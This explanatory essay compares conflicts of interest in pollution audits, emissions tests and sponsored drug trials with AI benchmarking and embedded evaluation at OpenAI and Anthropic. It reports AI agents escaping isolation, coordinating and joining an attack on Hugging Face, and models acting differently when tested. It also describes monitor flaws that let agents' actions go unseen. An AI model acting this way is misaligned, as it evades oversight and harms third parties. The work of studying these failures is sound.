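Stations close together might also have had better-maintained cars to test, or learned tricks from each other. Bennett and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations with 442 stations that tested only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a university or a city government, and had no customers to lose. These stations were no more lenient when other stations were nearby.

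Competition between stations increased leniency most for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes, but its internal monitors then need some driving before they work again. The state let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two monitors unready but allowed newer cars only one, so cheating was harder with newer cars. Competition affected new stations more than established ones, and it had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched stations.

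Competition from close neighbours probably explains only a small part of the cheating, since a station with no rival within two blocks still wants its customers to return. Earlier studies of an older test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Enforcement didn't remove the incentive, although New York made nearly 7,000 official checks in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

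Competition can encourage cheating by the makers of a product as well as by its testers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition between car models to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were in a laboratory test and run differently, so an honest tester who followed the official procedure would have reported a false result.

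### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

A drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it too, so it has less need to find a lenient auditor. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, a non-profit that summarises medical evidence.

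Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less well with their results.

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. A reader who used the usual checklist of methods to look for biased studies would have found nothing wrong with many of them.

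A tendency for companies to sponsor better products can't fully explain this pattern, because it also appears when rival drugs are compared with each other. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of sponsored trials comparing rival antipsychotics. Two companies could each sponsor a trial of the same two drugs and each get a result favouring its own. They could do this without inventing data, for instance by choosing a convenient dose of the competitor's drug. Industrial selection could have a similar effect.

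Withholding results makes judgements less reliable. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had to receive every trial that companies ran to win approval. The regulator judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the trials published in medical journals appeared positive, because companies had left most of the others unpublished or presented them more favourably. Turner and colleagues could measure this distortion only because the regulator, which was outside the companies, had a complete list of the trials.

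### People who gain from exposing faults

Auditors, rating agencies and testing stations in these markets all lose something when they report a fault. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited auditors with 10% of detections, the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7%, employees with 17%, and the media and industry-specific regulators with 13% each.

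Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of what the government recovers. These rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were unlikely. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

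Reputation was a weaker incentive, except for journalists who worked on large cases. Among employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Outsiders without special access exposed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two Volkswagen models that had passed their laboratory tests emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The council had expected to show that diesel cars in America were clean. An evaluator therefore doesn't always need a strong motive to expose a fault, as long as it has no reason to hide one and can take the measurement.

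In all these cases, evaluators' reliability depends heavily on whose favour they compete for. Those who compete for the audited party's business have a reason to lower their standards, and the vehicle tests are the clearest evidence that some do. People who gain from exposing faults sometimes find what auditors miss. But several findings count against a simple contrast between the two groups.

Reputation can reward honesty even when clients choose the auditor. In separate work on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. Financial auditors also exposed more frauds than the Securities and Exchange Commission did, even though they were paid by their clients and the commission's staff were not.

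The fraud study includes only alleged frauds that became public, so it can't show how many frauds everybody missed or how many accusations came to nothing. The prospect of a large reward may lead people to make more false accusations as well as more true ones. The study supports paying people to look for faults, but it doesn't show that readers should believe whatever they report.

### How far AI evaluation resembles these markets

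AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors under the old system, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a similar reason to be lenient. New evaluators may be under more pressure because they have no established clients, as new vehicle testing stations were. AI models that detect a test can also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody programmed them to cheat.

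AI evaluation also differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in practical ways. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants, so a computer could assign any of them to any plant, whereas few organisations can test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, and their skills aren't interchangeable. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, an evaluator that offends one may lose a large share of its work. An auditor in Ahmedabad had hundreds of other plants to approach. The Pollution Control Board could also shut down factories, and the dirtiest were most at risk.

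The most important difference is whether anyone can find out afterwards what the right answer was.

| Report | What someone can check later | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution reading | The same pollutant at the same outlet | Days |
| Vehicle emissions test | The same car, in a test or on the road | Days |
| Credit rating | Whether the borrower defaults | Years |
| Drug trial | How patients fare in a larger or longer trial | Years |
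| AI benchmark score | The same version's score on the same questions | Days, if the version is still available |
| Claim that an AI model's safeguards will stop amateurs | Whether amateurs get useful help from it | Months in a realistic trial, or perhaps never |

Benchmark scores may be easier to check than pollution readings. A factory's waste water changes from day to day, so one back-check that disagrees with an auditor proves little, and Duflo and colleagues had to compare averages. A second team can give the same version of a model the same questions thousands of times. An evaluator who invented a score would therefore run a serious risk of being caught, if the developer let someone repeat the test.

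An AI system's test score is only indirect evidence that the system is safe. Auditors in Gujarat measured the concentration of pollutants in waste water, which is what the law limited. No law or natural unit defines how much help with a weapon is too much, and the rate at which a system refuses to help is at best a rough substitute. A favourable AI evaluation is therefore more like a sponsored drug trial, in which researchers can follow good procedures and report every number accurately after someone has chosen a comparison that favours the sponsor's drug.

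Suppose a regulator back-checked the commissioned evaluator's report on Heron. A second team would arrive unannounced, ask the same version a fifth of the original questions, and find that Heron refused nearly all of them. The evaluator would earn its bonus for accuracy. The back-check would not reveal that a red team could get through the safeguards in nine hours, because the evaluator had never claimed to test that. To find the weakness, the regulator would have to pay the second team to run a different test.

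## Public disputes over AI benchmarks and test results

The second team sent to re-examine Heron would need a regulator to fund it and secure its access. People who dispute published results about AI have usually had neither kind of help. They have relied on the original evaluators' published figures, what they learned as participants, or tests they could afford to run themselves. Four disputes since 2024 show how much critics can establish this way.

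### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. An AI model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

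In April 2025 the operators criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had entered a version of its new Llama 4 model customised to please human voters. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced their statement. The operators also released more than 2,000 contests for the public to inspect.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of two million contests among 243 models and found that developers could test many unnamed versions of a model at once and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

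Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and they noticed the problem through their work there. In November 2024 they complained to the operators that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals, and in the discussions that followed they learned that some companies were testing several versions privately.

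They also used Cohere's position to run an experiment, entering two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators, now called Arena, replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from noise by entering several copies and keeping the best score. The margins correspond to a standard error of about 11 points. At that level, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. This is like evaluator shopping, except that the developer varies the model instead of the evaluator.

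The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper is inconsistent, since a summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as people voted on the released model.

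New votes remove the luck but not the advantage of trying 27 genuinely different versions and releasing the one Arena's voters like best. When Cohere entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Arena thinks developers should choose versions this way, because a good benchmark helps people find the best model. Singh and colleagues think the practice rewards models for suiting Arena's voters, which matters to readers who take the score as a measure of general quality.

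In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the version a developer released. This disappointed Willison, because the main criticism was about the discarded scores. Arena's fuller reply was more useful, and in it Arena corrected the critics on some matters. For example, they had put the share of open models at 8.8%, while Arena put it at 40.9%. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the trained weights, which together come close to Arena's figure. It also includes the margins of error that Arena had accused the researchers of omitting.

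Arena changed too, though slowly. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that in July 2025 it began giving more weight to contests between rarely shown models. In September it began labelling the score of any model that voters had tested anonymously before its release as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release. Arena, then called LMArena, also published a policy that month under which models with higher scores were still more likely to appear in contests. By April 2026 it had made the chance of appearing roughly equal for all public models, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

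Arena has not adopted the researchers' first recommendation, that every score become public and stay public. Developers may still test many versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished. They would lose most from this change, and Arena depends on them for unreleased models. By October 2026 Arena was also addressing notices to "our customers", so it presumably has income to protect as well as a reputation.

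### Who had seen the FrontierMath answers

The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and kept them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Early models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, which most of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding until the day o3 was announced. In January, an Epoch contractor publicised the funding in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor had heard only second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Within days Epoch's associate director had apologised, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying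 the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had this access. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50.

Nobody showed that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the model's development, and the project's lead at Epoch believed its report. But he also said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 itself on the 50 reserved questions, and that set was not yet complete. Until then, OpenAI was the only source for a score that readers had taken for an outside measurement.

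The 50 reserved questions are a sensible but weak safeguard. A model with an unfair advantage on the other 250 should do noticeably worse on the reserved ones. But with so few questions, a model that scored 25% on the larger set could score 13 percentage points lower on the smaller one by chance, so only severe contamination would be noticeable. OpenAI could also read the reserved questions, though not their solutions.

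The conflict of interest became public about ten weeks after Epoch introduced the benchmark and a month after the score made headlines. Outsiders could not have found it by repeating the test, since they had neither the questions nor the model. An insider had to reveal it, much as employees exposed many of the American corporate frauds. Epoch had no obvious wish to deceive anyone, but it needed a great deal of money to write the problems, and that money came from a company whose models the problems would test.

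### A joke that passed for a rebuttal

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that used puzzles to test "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Dubach (2025), in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but all the models failed completely once the puzzles became hard enough. Supplying the solution method did not help. The abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, adds that the models' reasoning effort fell near the point of failure even though they had room to write more.

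Within days people were sharing a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen of the foundation Open Philanthropy and "C. Opus", Anthropic's model Claude. Its main argument, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), was that Apple had measured how much text the models could produce rather than how well they reasoned. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called the reply a detailed rebuttal.

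One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. According to the reply, Apple had made the models write out the full list of moves at every step. gjm11, a commenter on a programmers' forum, agreed with another critic that this was false. If each move takes ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write), one list for ten discs needs about 10,000 tokens, while repeating the growing list at every step would need more than five million.

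Part of the reply was still reasonable. For 15 discs, even a single list of moves would take about 330,000 tokens, more than models of that time could write in one answer, so failure on such a puzzle is weak evidence about their reasoning. The false claim obscured the question of whether the models had already failed on puzzles with fewer discs.

Lawsen then explained that he had written the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. The Decoder reported that he was surprised so many people had taken it seriously. Gary Marcus gleefully spread the news in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long doubted that language models can reason. His incentive to find mistakes in the reply was as strong as the incentive of the models' admirers to overlook them.

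This part of the dispute fits Popper's account of criticism, since people with opposed biases checked an argument that anyone could check. But the flaws in the rebuttal did not show that Apple was right, and Apple's strongest claims were about models such as o3-mini, which newer models have far surpassed.

### Whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making a biological threat. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each completed five written tasks. Half of the participants had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points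 on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25.

OpenAI described this as a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. It had applied a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. If researchers test 20 things that make no difference, on average one will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the correction lowers the threshold to 0.25%. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

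Marcus argued that the footnote contained the real finding. He reasoned that the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that a single test of that question needs no correction. He used only the published figures. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* reported his objection alongside OpenAI's conclusion, and the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* added a note about it.

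Marcus seems right about the main test, but some of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have abler members, it would tend to do better on every task. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur about 17% of the time. Picking the most striking of several tasks also makes a chance result more likely to look meaningful, which is the problem Bonferroni's correction addresses.

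On its page, OpenAI still calls the differences not significant, but it also says that GPT-4 may help experts and that a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. That difference in harm is a good reason not to use a test designed to prevent false alarms. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* seven weeks after the study appeared, thought that both OpenAI and the think tank RAND, which had reached a similar conclusion, might have overstated their results. Both had tested planning or finding information, which falls far short of making anything. Walsh also described a dilemma over who should pay for better studies. People will suspect a study that a developer funds, but a non-profit with its own money may not get the modified models that OpenAI's experts used.

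The most ambitious attempt so far had money from both kinds of funder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit Active Site, randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. These participants could choose among leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5, all with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

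The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Several precautions made it hard for anyone to manipulate the result. The researchers registered their main question before the trial began, the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI, and the analysis code is public.

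The reassuring headline has the same weakness Marcus found in OpenAI's study. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

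Other evidence from the same month looked very different. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a study by the company Scale AI in which novices using AI scored 28% on a virology test on which experts had averaged 22%. Both findings can be true, because the Scale AI study graded answers to questions, while the other study graded what people produced in a laboratory.

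In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans revised the explanation of the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Many people had assumed that the novices failed because they lacked the hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial is a poor guide to current models. The completion rates alone could not have shown this.

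The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results. Estimates converged far less during eight weeks of argument in the institute's earlier project on AI catastrophe. However, the forecasters saw each other's estimates at the same time as the trial's results, which may have been enough to draw them together, as it was for the students in Zurich.

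### What the critics needed

| Dispute | What critics could examine | What it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public voting records, plus Cohere's own data and entries | A team of thirteen and a place on the leaderboard | Some rules, after three to five months; developers can still keep scores private |
| FrontierMath | Little, except from inside the project | A forum post by a contractor | Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding and access within ten weeks |
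| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Puzzles that anyone can work through | Arithmetic | The author of the best-known rebuttal disowned it |
| OpenAI's biology study | Published averages and data | A blog post | OpenAI kept its conclusion; a laboratory trial followed two years later |

Money hardly mattered when people could check an argument from the published text. Marcus needed no funding to question OpenAI's statistics, and neither did the commenter who noticed the error about the Tower of Hanoi. But this kind of criticism can only show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, so Marcus could show that OpenAI had no grounds for reassurance but not how dangerous GPT-4 was.

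Finding that out required new evidence from a laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months, with quicker benchmarks in between, and considers skilled staff scarcer than money. Such trials may also need the developers' cooperation, since ordinary customers can't switch off a model's safety filters.

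Sharing data helped most when it included results that someone had a reason to hide. Arena had published a large share of its votes, which allowed Singh and colleagues to show that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. It had not published the scores of Meta's discarded versions, so outsiders could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among its versions. The researchers had to estimate the gain from a simulation and a small experiment. Arena, which had the scores needed to settle the question, could then dispute their estimate.

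The critics also had motives that other people with doubts might lack. Cohere was a competitor with a grievance, Marcus had an audience for criticism of AI companies, and Lawsen enjoyed making his criticism. A university group that suspected similar problems at Arena would have had the public records, but probably not the private entries or the time to investigate.

### Errors that nobody disputed

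All four disputes concern famous companies or benchmarks, and each is known because somebody objected. Like the known corporate frauds, they can't show how many errors everybody missed. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 published results contain a serious error and critics catch four. Anyone who studied the disputes would find only those four and might conclude that open criticism works well, because the other 36 flawed results would look the same as the 960 sound ones.

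The delays in the table are misleading for a similar reason. An error made in 2024 that somebody will expose in 2030 is not yet on any list, so the known cases are mostly errors that people found quickly.

A better estimate would require retesting a random sample of published results, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Duflo and colleagues exposed the false readings in Gujarat this way, in a market where almost nobody was publicly disputing them.

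## Evaluators and red teams that depend on AI developers

Retesting a random sample of evaluations would be especially hard for the leading AI models, because developers decide which outsiders may test a model before its release or see how the company uses it internally. Some of these outsiders have published the terms they work under, which vary a good deal but nearly all give the developer some influence over what the public learns.

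### Choosing the evaluator and setting the deadline

Outside tests of unreleased models still depend mostly on voluntary agreements. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models. It did the other 3 without the developer's involvement, on DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download.

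Evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four days, although a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten, who works at another evaluator, Palisade Research, told NPR that groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A team with four days will mostly run tests it already has, so short deadlines favour quick methods, much as drug companies' money did in cardiology.

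Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can find faults that remote testing misses. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw the employee found. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

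### Who can edit or block a report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. They had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier contracts that required it to submit some reports for approval.

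The companies had other ways to limit what METR published. Each could remove confidential information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Even Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical reader can conclude nothing from a company's absence without knowing that it took part.

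METR's next investigation was potentially more embarrassing for a developer. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a test in which the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees to investigate, along with one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. As two experts told Common Dreams, the only outsiders known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

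METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and its response to the incident was out of scope. OpenAI could redact any confidential information except a general description of these terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone as a result. They had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others.

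Criticism also improved this investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back to resolve this. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. OpenAI was willing to act on these objections, which Longino calls uptake, although the exchange took place in private.

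METR and Redwood had less freedom to publish the results of another project that summer, a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also could not decide on their own to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

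### Payment and free computing

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It could probably have afforded to pay for this, since CNBC (2026) reports that donors had committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in the whole of 2024. OpenAI's cooperation would have been harder to replace. Only OpenAI could supply the transcripts, and it raised its usual usage limits for the AI that the investigators relied on to help them read about 1,300 very long ones.

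METR is still much smaller than the companies it assesses. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading developers have thousands. Those developers have also raised tens of billions of dollars each, and $10 billion is about 140 times METR's new funding commitments.

Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to supply embedded evaluators. It said publicly that it was doing so because the work was urgent, and that it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. An unpaid evaluator has less reason to fear this, but the developer can still deny it access next time.

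### From the September pledges to the November pilots

In September 2026, with the Hugging Face attack still in the news, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". On 29 September executives of six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House in which they pledged, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had by then announced its arrangement with Accenture. In October CNBC reported that the company was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money.

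On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the evaluators may have access to, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and discussions with the staff responsible.

Critics replied that few employees work under such restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another, and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI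 answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

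The table compares the terms of OpenAI's pilots with those of METR's earlier work.

| Assessment | People and time | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four developers, early 2026 | One-month assessment window | METR's own report, minus confidential information; a company could leave silently |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | A detailed report; OpenAI could redact anything confidential |
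| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks at first | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and access equal to that of employees who do similar work. OpenAI's pilots fall far short of this, but Apollo's contract is better than the one METR and Redwood had for the monitoring test, because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If Heron's embedded evaluator had worked under the same terms, it could have told readers that Larkfield had removed something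 important, even if it could not mention the hurried patch.

Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but also gives it some control over employees' testimony against it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal, and a sceptical reader can draw conclusions from it.

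### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees to find the data and explain what it means. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He added that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected a leak, but he denied leaking anything, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni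 called the stated reason a pretext, and Korbak believed OpenAI had instead dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It gave no details, saying that it usually keeps employment matters private.

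Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The two sides may partly be describing the same conversations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. One side could regard such a conversation as a leak and the other as ordinary cooperation, especially if nobody had written down what could be shared.

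Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees say less to evaluators if they don't know which conversations might get them fired. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak, though this is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company. OpenAI's approved list may reassure the employees on it, but it is less likely to help someone in another department who has noticed a problem.

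### How far evaluators soften their findings

METR admits that its relationships with developers affect its reports. The *Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR relies on good working relationships with developers, and that this influenced both the option of silent withdrawal and how readily it accepted redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The Hugging Face investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports.

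These admissions are good evidence that some softening happens, because an evaluator has little reason to make them up. They are much weaker evidence about how much the softening matters. Any careful evaluator leaves out claims it can't defend, and this misleads readers only if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard.

Suppose an evaluator has ten flattering claims and ten unflattering ones, each 80% likely to be true. It publishes flattering claims if it is at least 70% sure of them, but unflattering ones only if it is at least 90% sure. Its report will contain all ten flattering claims and none of the unflattering ones. About eight of the published claims will be true, so someone who checked the report sentence by sentence would find it fairly accurate.

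METR's published findings count against the idea that it suppresses whatever developers dislike. It publicly reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and that agents inside all four developers could plausibly start small unauthorised operations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was right that OpenAI could limit METR's future access if it disliked the result. But the commenter went too far in arguing that OpenAI's editorial power meant nobody could call the report independent in any sense, given what the report contains.

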